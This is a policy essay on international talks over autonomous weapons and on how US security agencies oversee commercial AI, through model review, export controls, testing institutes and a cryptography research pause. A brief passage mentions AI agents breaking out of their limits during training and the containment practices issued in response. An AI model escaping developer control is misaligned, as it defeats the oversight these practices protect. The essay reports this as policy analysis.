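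At the review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines. The delegates reached a compromise at 4:30 on Saturday morning.

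According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president told reporters that some governments would not accept the word "negotiate". The experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calls this a "significant achievement".

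The experts now have to produce an agreement and not just a list of its possible contents, which is a small step forward. But this falls well short of the finished treaty that the UN Secretary-General had wanted by the end of 2026, and any member can still block the result in 2028.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons aren't binding. They go through the Assembly's disarmament committee before the full Assembly votes.

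| Subject | Vote |
|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (committee) | 164 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 (committee) | 161 for, 3 against, 13 abstaining |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (committee) | 156 for, 5 against, 8 abstaining |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 (full Assembly) | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstaining |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 (committee) | 163 for, 5 against |
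| Military AI in general, 2025 (committee) | 166 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 (full Assembly) | 118 for, 9 against, 44 abstaining |

Small changes in the vote from year to year mean little, because the count also shifts within the same year. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024) reports that the 2023 resolution won 164 votes in committee but 152 in the full Assembly, while the 2024 resolution rose from 161 to 166.

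The United States has made an important shift from supporting UN resolutions on autonomous weapons to opposing them. It voted in favour in 2023. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that India and Russia voted against that year and China abstained. By October 2026 the United States was one of five opponents, with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). It also opposed the 2025 resolution on military AI in general, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

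The most revealing vote was on a resolution calling for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it, although most have already promised something similar on their own. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and the other three abstained. These governments seem willing to make a promise they can interpret for themselves, but not to let other countries set its terms.

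### The summits and the American declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), to agree on non-binding principles. More than 50 countries endorsed the first summit's document in The Hague in 2023, including China and the United States. More than 60 endorsed the second in Seoul in 2024, but China did not.

At the third summit on military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed the joint declaration. Some other governments hesitated because of tensions between the United States and Europe, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026). Of the 85 countries that attended, 40 had endorsed the declaration by late February. A later list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45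 names, including Britain, France, Germany, Pakistan and Ukraine, but not Russia, India or Israel.

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that the document also omits three of the five main recommendations of the summits' own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear launches, a permanent forum for dialogue and a network of experts. No country has said it will host a fourth summit.

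The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of weapons, test systems, train their users and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the version other countries joined that November did not.

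Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024. The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn, but it refused to sign the A Coruña document, which contains similar commitments, and voted against the UN resolutions. The declaration has therefore probably lost its main sponsor in practice.

### What the main powers want

Military officers and defence ministry lawyers sit in many of the Geneva delegations, and they have good reasons to protect weapons their forces may need. The consensus rule helps them do so, because it lets a government praise the talks while blocking any outcome that would restrict it.

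Russia is the most open about opposing new restrictions. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that Russia saw no convincing argument for them and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the transcript in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia, which would lose its veto in any forum that decides by majority, also said that moving the discussion to another forum would be counterproductive.

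The United States wants to clarify how existing law applies, and has proposed several more years of work by specialists along with voluntary exchanges about national practice. These exchanges could be useful, especially for countries that have never reviewed an autonomous weapon, but they would not oblige the Pentagon to change anything.

China told the same meeting that it supports developing rules for new technology. It also supports a ban, but defines the weapons in question narrowly. In a 2018 paper, it described them as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban defined this way would exempt almost every practical system.

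India says the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the right place for the talks because the major military powers belong to it. It wants more time, opposes "stigmatization" of new technology and stresses that countries face different threats. It has softened its vote since 2023, but it still opposes a quick treaty.

More than 70 countries say they are ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria and Brazil want a binding protocol soon. Ukraine's forces depend heavily on drones, but it supports a protocol or is at least open to one, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Singapore shares the aim of binding rules but doubts that a treaty would work without the countries that have the most advanced weapons.

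Singapore's objection is serious, but if the treaty's supporters wait for the major powers, those powers can delay it indefinitely.

### A definition that suits the Pentagon

Governments have to agree on which weapons count as autonomous before they can limit them. The September text defines these weapons by what they are capable of doing. The experts considered and rejected definitions based on intended purpose, as their chair explained in a meeting that the UN transcribed. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the definition by saying that its drone was meant for something else.

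The text makes an exception for a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and the American delegate praised the definition as flexible and clear.

Even so, the definition is easier to apply than China's, and it covers many weapons that armies want. Like the directive, though, it probably leaves out decision-support software such as Maven.

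### The two-tier treaty

The proposed treaty would ban some autonomous weapons and put conditions on the rest. The experts' *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, shows how this could work. It would prohibit:

- using autonomous weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise can't comply with the laws of war
- using them if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires
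- using them to attack civilians
- making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully, apart from a few for training and developing defences.

Armed forces could use other autonomous weapons with human judgement and control suited to the circumstances. They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should also be able to deactivate a weapon in time and prevent it from significantly changing its mission without a person's involvement.

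The second tier would allow an army to send out a drone for half an hour to destroy one model of tank within a ten-kilometre square, if the army had tested the drone and knew that civilians were unlikely to be in danger. A drone that targets anyone carrying a rifle is a harder case. The draft says that armies "should" restrict autonomous weapons to military objects, which leaves room for exceptions. The ban on targeting people that the ICRC (2026) proposes would rule out such a drone.

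Most of the draft's first tier would repeat existing law, since attacking civilians is a crime with any weapon. Its main additions are restrictions on making and selling unlawful systems. The second tier would probably change more, because the laws of war don't require a commander to set a time limit on a drone's search.

The final text of September 2026 is weaker. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on removing references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Brazil complained that the experts had also weakened the prohibitions, including the one on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Without predictability and traceability, investigators would find it much harder to show that an army had broken the remaining rules.

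### Why limits on autonomy are hard to check

A drone's software might find vehicles and draw a box around each one on the pilot's screen, but require the pilot to press a button before the drone attacks. A programmer could remove that step with a small change to the code, without changing the drone's body, camera or processor. An inspector who examined the drone would therefore know little about what it could do the next day.

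Defining weapons by capability doesn't solve this. If a drone counts as autonomous whenever its hardware could run the right software, the definition covers a large share of modern drones. If it counts only when the software is installed, inspectors would have to examine the software, and governments would have to let them.

International agreements show little sign of limiting military AI. The December draft has no outside inspections. Each state would review its own weapons, investigate its own incidents, and choose whether to share its methods. Turkey said in September that nothing in the final text should require anyone to share source code or training data. The experts also failed to settle when a modified weapon needs a new legal review, which is a large gap for weapons that armies may update every few weeks.

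Inspectors could examine a random sample of drones. If 1 per cent of a large stock had forbidden software, inspectors would have about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one such drone by checking 50, and a 95 per cent chance by checking 300. But the army could delete the software before the visit and reinstall it afterwards.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who campaign for a ban, suggested a different method in 2013. A weapon would record who authorised each attack and what that person saw. The army would keep the record secret but give an international body a "hash", a short code computed from the record. If someone later alleged an unlawful attack, the army would hand over the record and the body would recompute the code, which would no longer match if the record had been altered.

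This method would protect military secrets and detect whether an army had edited its records after a scandal, but it would miss attacks the army never recorded. It could prove that someone pressed a button, but not that they had thought about it. It is therefore better suited to helping governments prove their own good conduct than to catching determined cheats.

Another approach is to limit things that outsiders can see, such as the number of armed drones, their range or where they operate. Investigators can also examine wreckage, but as with the Russian V2U, wreckage is weak evidence of what the software did. Limits on visible features would also restrict drones that people fly themselves. Ukraine is unlikely to accept a limit on its number of drones while Russia is attacking it.

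### What past agreements had in common

Governments have limited other weapons with very different degrees of success.

| | Could armed forces do without it? | Can outsiders check? | Did the major powers join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Yes | Partly, from victims' injuries | Yes |
| Landmines (1997) | Many thought so | Partly | No |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
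| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear limits | They kept the weapons they thought they needed | Yes | The two largest nuclear powers did |
| Autonomous weapons | Increasingly not | Hardly | Not so far |

Campaigners for limits on autonomous weapons often cite blinding lasers, which governments banned before any army had used them widely. The ban is a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments have also discussed autonomous weapons. It has no inspections, and has held up mainly because armies had little use for a weapon designed to blind people and could keep lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Armies have much more use for autonomous weapons.

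The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can control a technology with many civilian uses. Inspectors visit chemical factories, and laboratories can find traces of a nerve agent long after an attack. The United States destroyed the last declared stockpile in July 2023. The treaty didn't stop Syria from using chemical weapons after joining, but investigators were able to establish that it had done so. An agreement on military AI would be harder to verify because software doesn't leave similar physical traces.

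Nuclear arms control depended on weapons being few, large and expensive, which let satellites count the silos and submarines. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that criminal groups can't build a nuclear missile, but they can buy or make autonomous weapons. Even the nuclear agreements needed political will to survive. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

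A treaty on autonomous weapons might borrow a counting rule from nuclear arms control. Satellites couldn't see how many warheads a missile carried, so the 1979 SALT II treaty counted every missile of a type as having multiple warheads once its owner had tested that type with them. The new treaty could treat every drone of a given model as autonomous once anyone had demonstrated one choosing its own targets, so inspectors wouldn't have to check each drone. But a missile test is visible from far away, whereas an army can test drone software indoors or in a simulation.

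### Leaving the consensus rule behind

The landmine treaty is the closest precedent for what campaigners may try next. When talks under the CCW produced only modest limits on mines in 1996, Canada and its allies negotiated a ban outside the CCW, in a process that gave no state a veto. The Greek site InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials now say governments should be prepared to do the same for autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots also raises the possibility of a conference open to all states.

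More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, and the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had all left by February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Countries with a hostile neighbour are also the most likely to want autonomous weapons, and the least likely to give them up unless that neighbour does too.

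A treaty backed by most states could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and discourage companies in member countries from developing the kinds it bans. Its effect would be much smaller if China stayed out, since Russia and Ukraine build their drones largely from Chinese parts. South Africa wants negotiations but warned in September that moving them outside the convention might deepen divisions between states.

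Governments could more easily agree on how their autonomous systems should behave near each other's forces. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union adopted rules to prevent their ships and aircraft from colliding or manoeuvring dangerously near each other at sea. Similar rules could require drone boats to keep a certain distance from crewed warships, whether a person or software is steering them. Each side could check this with its own radar, without inspecting the other's software. Such rules would not protect people under drone attack in Ukraine or Sudan, but they could prevent some of the accidents most likely to start a war between major powers.

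## How security agencies shape the rules for AI in general

Governments that resist binding limits on their own weapons have moved faster to supervise commercial AI. In the United States, the NSA, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's spy agencies, now handle much of this supervision. They test models before release, help decide who may buy advanced chips, ask researchers to keep findings secret and advise the president. European governments have mostly used their influence to exempt their armed forces and intelligence services from the rules.

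### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers didn't know about. Anyone with such a model could fix the flaws or exploit them. The Trump administration had reportedly been considering a review of new models since at least the spring, and an early draft would have made it mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

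Trump was due to sign a later draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says he reportedly did so because David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, had raised concerns. That draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, while the order Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30.

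The voluntary process in the White House order begins when a developer asks whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber abilities exceed the secret threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting other agencies and White House advisers. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to get a covered model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

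The government's 30 days with the model end when the trusted partners get it, and the order sets no limit on the time between then and the public release. The order also gives nobody the power to stop a release.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos, which only selected customers could use, and to Fable, a related model that Anthropic had released to the public. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable in the US as well as abroad, probably because it couldn't keep the model open to the American public while blocking every foreigner. The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

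On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration had cleared a broad release by 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

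They are correct about the pressure, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its main product for 19 days will find it hard to treat the next request as optional. But the government's power to impose that loss came from export law. It had that power before the June order and would keep it if a future president cancelled the order.

Experts also disagree about whether the controls were justified. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Tech Policy Press that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, but not the "unbeatable cyber God" that people made it out to be. He partly blames Anthropic for the alarm, because the company had promoted Mythos as far beyond every other model.

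### How the framework has worked since August

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the detailed framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The June order makes only the benchmarks and the threshold secret. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

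Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were.

Keeping the AI review framework secret is hardest on small developers. A start-up can't recall an open model once it is published, so it needs to know beforehand whether the model is over the framework's threshold, while a large company can ask its contacts in Washington. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of its preview, and that groups on the left and right want the framework's text published.

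The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The White House doesn't appear to have released it since. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models the NSA has tested, how many it has designated or whether any developer has refused to take part.

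OpenAI's later release of its Astra model looks like what the framework is supposed to produce. On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber functions at first (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). But OpenAI has its own policy for dangerous capabilities, so it might have done the same without the government. Semafor had reported in August that the framework would probably mirror tests already under way.

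The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the tests, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. These centres rely on the Pentagon rather than AI developers for money, so they would be better at resisting a company than at contradicting the NSA.

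De Mooy accepts that governments may review models with advanced cyber abilities before release, but wants the threshold for review to be public. Export rules for encryption used to state the key length above which a product needed approval, while the government kept its code-breaking methods secret. AI has no equally simple measure, but the government could still publish a rough threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training, and keep the detailed tests classified.

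### The testing institutes turn to security

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023. Both have since dropped the word "safety" from their names.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, not on bias or freedom of speech. It also planned for the institute to work more closely with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory and to form a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

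The American institute had started to move the same way under President Biden. In November 2024 it set up a task force with the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies to test models for national security risks. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to put cyber, biological and chemical risks first. The administration also told it to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that would burden American companies. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

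CAISI has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of the president's offices.

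Critics fear that political appointees will now alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. Either could happen, but outsiders will find it hard to detect interference in unpublished reports.

The centre still produces some public guidance. In October it worked with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents break out of their limits during training or testing. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting an agent down, confirming it is contained before restarting work, and telling the government (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). This is useful advice on loss of control, which is a safety problem even when no spy or criminal is involved.

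The British institute has similarly turned to security but still publishes much of its research. A security focus therefore doesn't require an institute to go silent, as the American centre has.

### The exemption in Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as public agencies.

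The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. In their 2022 version, national governments extended the exclusion to defence and national security. The European Parliament's version did not include this broader exclusion, but the governments kept it in the final law.

The legal argument for excluding military uses from the EU's AI Act was that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. That made some kind of military exclusion almost inevitable, but its broader wording was more of a political choice. The wording matters most for surveillance. The Act strictly limits when police can use live facial recognition in public places. An intelligence service that used the same cameras and software solely for national security would be outside those limits, although national law and human rights law would still apply.

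The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. The Act applies to a system that a company sells to both an army and a hospital, and to a system built for soldiers if police start using it. A developer that offers a general-purpose model to ordinary businesses must still follow the Act's rules for such models if it also signs a defence contract.

Governments could still stretch the term "national security" to cover protests or migration. The EU's highest court ruled in 2020, in cases about telephone and internet records, that a government can't avoid EU law just by invoking national security. The AI Act excludes national security more explicitly than the law in those cases did, so judges will probably have to decide how far the exclusion goes.

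The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, took a similar approach in its 2024 AI treaty. The treaty excludes national defence and doesn't require governments to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Defence bodies have thus influenced two of the most important international AI laws mainly by remaining outside their scope.

### The request to pause cryptography research

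Encryption protects messages and bank payments with mathematical problems that should take far too long to solve. AI models have become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in some encryption methods.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a reduced version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

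Later findings were more sensitive. On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had told it about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption. It urged organisations to move quickly to "post-quantum" methods, which rely on different mathematics and are also meant to resist future quantum computers. In a second statement, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said the advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat, according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*.

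The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The NSA did not immediately respond to questions about this from the news agency AFP. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which small teams could continue if they coordinated closely with the agency.

The companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December, saying they had reported the weaknesses promptly and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when", in the wording of OpenAI's published version. They announced no pause, and AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) quotes their argument that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". Anthropic (2026) says both companies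 now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The NSA therefore seems to have influenced what the companies published more than whether they continued the research. It tried this before in the early 1980s, when some academic cryptographers voluntarily agreed to send it their papers before publication. A voluntary request could work better now because only a few companies have models this capable, but it would work for a shorter time if foreign developers are only months behind.

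Delaying publication of the details is easy to defend, because security researchers normally give a manufacturer time to repair a flaw before they describe it in public. Suspending the research is harder to justify, because defenders also need to know which other systems are unsafe. The best argument for a suspension is that someone could steal the findings from a company's computers, but confining the work to small teams would reduce that danger and let the research continue.

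The NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so it has reasons both to fix any weakness and to exploit it. In 2006 NIST adopted a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Documents leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the generator contained a back door, and NIST withdrew it the next year. In December 2026, by contrast, the NSA told everyone to replace the vulnerable encryption, which should also make its own interception harder. This is good evidence that the NSA put protecting communications first in this case, though outsiders don't know what else the companies reported.

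### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, mainly to slow China's military modernisation. The Schmidt commission had recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment the year before. Commerce runs the licensing system, but the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments help review applications.

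The chip controls probably affect Chinese companies more than the Chinese armed forces. The PLA laboratory that wanted 16 Nvidia chips could hide them in a suitcase or two, but a company needs tens of thousands to train a frontier model. Although the controls have a military purpose, they have therefore become one of the main limits on civilian AI in China.

Companies lobby for export controls that suit their commercial interests. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reports that in March 2025 Anthropic urged the US government to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Tighter controls would also have hampered Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia lobbied against restrictions because it wanted to sell the chips. The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, reversed that decision in the summer, and in December said Nvidia could sell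 a much more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Security arguments can lead to controls like these, but commercial arguments sometimes outweigh them.

### Advisers, reservists and board members

The people who advise defence establishments on AI often come from the companies that sell it, as Schmidt and some members of his commission did. In June 2025 the US Army went further and made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on technology. They know things about AI that few career officers do, and the Army could never match their salaries. They also learn what the Army worries about and what it might want to buy, which would be valuable to their employers even if they never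 discussed a contract.

People also move from security agencies to AI developers. Paul Nakasone retired as the NSA's director in early 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. The NSA now decides whether OpenAI's models count as covered. There is no public evidence that Nakasone has influenced such a decision. Still, he knows how the agency's officials think, and a small developer almost certainly has no one like him on its board.

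American law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but agencies can grant waivers. Sacks received waivers that let him keep some technology investments while he worked on AI policy. The law also does little about shared assumptions, since an adviser who owns no stock may still believe that what is good for American AI companies is good for the country.

These ties don't always give security agencies more power. If the reports about 21 May are right, Sacks made the most consequential intervention by an adviser in 2026, and it led to an order with a shorter review.

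### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new group called the Super Intelligence Force. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that this gave an intelligence chief the lead in broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy.

Clayton is a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, rather than a career spy. He has suggested that AI rules could develop through discussion with the industry, as financial regulators' risk models did. The group's other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members. Sacks and the former secretary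 of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

The group has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report would be due around early February 2027. Its charter reportedly covers cyber attacks, biological threats, the water supply, finance, energy and transport, along with civil liberties and the harm that too much regulation could do. It also covers whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards.

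Five days before the announcement of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force", the heads of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed a voluntary accord with Trump on safety checks and outside reviews. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the first announcements that gave the force a role in enforcing the accord.

The group has since begun to follow up on the accord, though it has no power to punish. On 3 December its members met the companies and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The deadlines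 make it easier to see which companies are late, but leave open what a good audit would have to examine and whether the public will see it.

### Why put security agencies in charge?

Security agencies know more than anyone else in government about how hostile states and criminals attack computers. In June 2026, intelligence agencies from several countries warned that businesses had only "months" to prepare for powerful AI-assisted attacks, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. An agency that sees real attacks can judge whether a model's test results would matter in practice.

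Security agencies also employ people cleared to see classified information. To check whether a chatbot gives away dangerous details about nuclear weapons, a tester has to know which details are dangerous. Most of them are classified, so a consumer protection office could not do this work. In 2025 Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear warheads, built a filter to detect conversations involving such details.

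Security agencies can get a president's attention when other officials can't. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), and his administration has opposed regulation from the start. He still approved government testing once the danger was an attack on American computers. For this reason, many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI support letting security agencies lead, even if they would prefer a civilian regulator.

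Much of the industry also accepts this approach. In its March 2025 comments to the White House, Anthropic wanted the government to be able to assess any powerful model, foreign or American, for security risks. Google complained in its comments that policymakers paid too much attention to AI's risks, but it also supported working with the government on national security testing. A plan that both companies and the White House can accept is more likely to survive, though companies may also like it because it leaves so much else unregulated.

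### What a security lead gets wrong

The agencies that review these models also want to use them. Under the June order, the NSA can have access to a model that finds unknown software flaws for up to 30 days before the companies that need to fix those flaws get access. The NSA could report every flaw it finds, or keep a few for spying. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the model during this time, but those limits are part of the framework that the White House won't publish. Trump's Memorandum 11 also tells national security agencies to adopt the best commercial models without delay, so a reviewer who finds a serious fault may delay a colleague's project.

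A contract dispute can affect regulation. Michael negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, wrote the memo that called the company a supply chain risk, and now helps lead the group that oversees its safety promises. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies in conflict with the administration. The export controls on Anthropic ten days later fit both that warning and the official explanation, since Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws, and OpenAI, which was on better terms with the Pentagon, had to hold back a model too. Published criteria would help distinguish security decisions from political ones.

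Some harms get little attention because they don't look like attacks. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The June order supports this criticism. It does not address discrimination or jobs, and its threshold depends only on cyber ability. The order would cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tended to escape its developer's control, only if the model's cyber ability also met the threshold.

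Security officials tend to see AI as a contest with other states. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. Someone who believes that will hesitate to slow an American developer. But Trump held this view long before he chose Clayton, and has said he doesn't want to work with President Xi on governing AI. A different leader for the group would probably have had the same instructions.

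### Which risks have gained and lost attention

The record since 2023 supports parts of both cases. The last column of the table is a judgement about what would have happened if security agencies had not played a leading role.

| Issue | What changed | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyber attacks | Secret government tests, and delays to two companies' models | Tests probably, delays probably not |
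| Weak encryption | Companies brought forward upgrades to 2027 | Mostly, because AI companies found the weaknesses |
| Agents escaping control | Voluntary practices and an accord with companies | Probably, after several public incidents |
| Bias and discrimination | Both testing institutes moved away from it | Yes in the United States, less clearly in Britain |
| Effects on jobs | No testing or review comparable to that for cyber attacks | Probably |
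| Public test results | The American centre stopped publishing | Unclear |

Cyber attacks have gained the most from AI. Before Trump returned to office, Biden's 2024 memorandum had already told the NSA to develop fast classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. Anthropic chose to keep its Mythos model from the public before the government restricted it. Some official testing of such models would very likely exist today under any president.

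Government pressure has most clearly affected release dates, keeping Fable offline for 19 days and delaying GPT-5.6 by about 12. This may have given some organisations time to repair their systems, but nobody has published evidence that the delays prevented any attacks. The delays also left users without access and cost the companies money.

American and British authorities already wanted organisations to upgrade their encryption by the start of 2031. The internet company Cloudflare moved its own deadline from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information". That information came from AI companies, but the NSA's public warning probably persuaded many organisations that would have ignored a developer's blog post.

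Security agencies are only partly to blame for the neglect of rights. Trump's administration opposed work on bias for ideological reasons, and would probably have stopped it even at a purely civilian institute. Employment was never a main subject of either institute. But the security framing made these choices easier to defend, because officials can say the government is dealing with "serious" risks and leave the others out.

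A different arrangement could help most by reducing secrecy. The NSA could continue to run the classified tests while a civilian agency published the rough threshold, the length of each review and its outcome. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with compulsory disclosure and a right to challenge the decision in court. A company could then ask a judge whether the government had restricted its model because it was dangerous or because of a dispute between its chief executive and the Pentagon.
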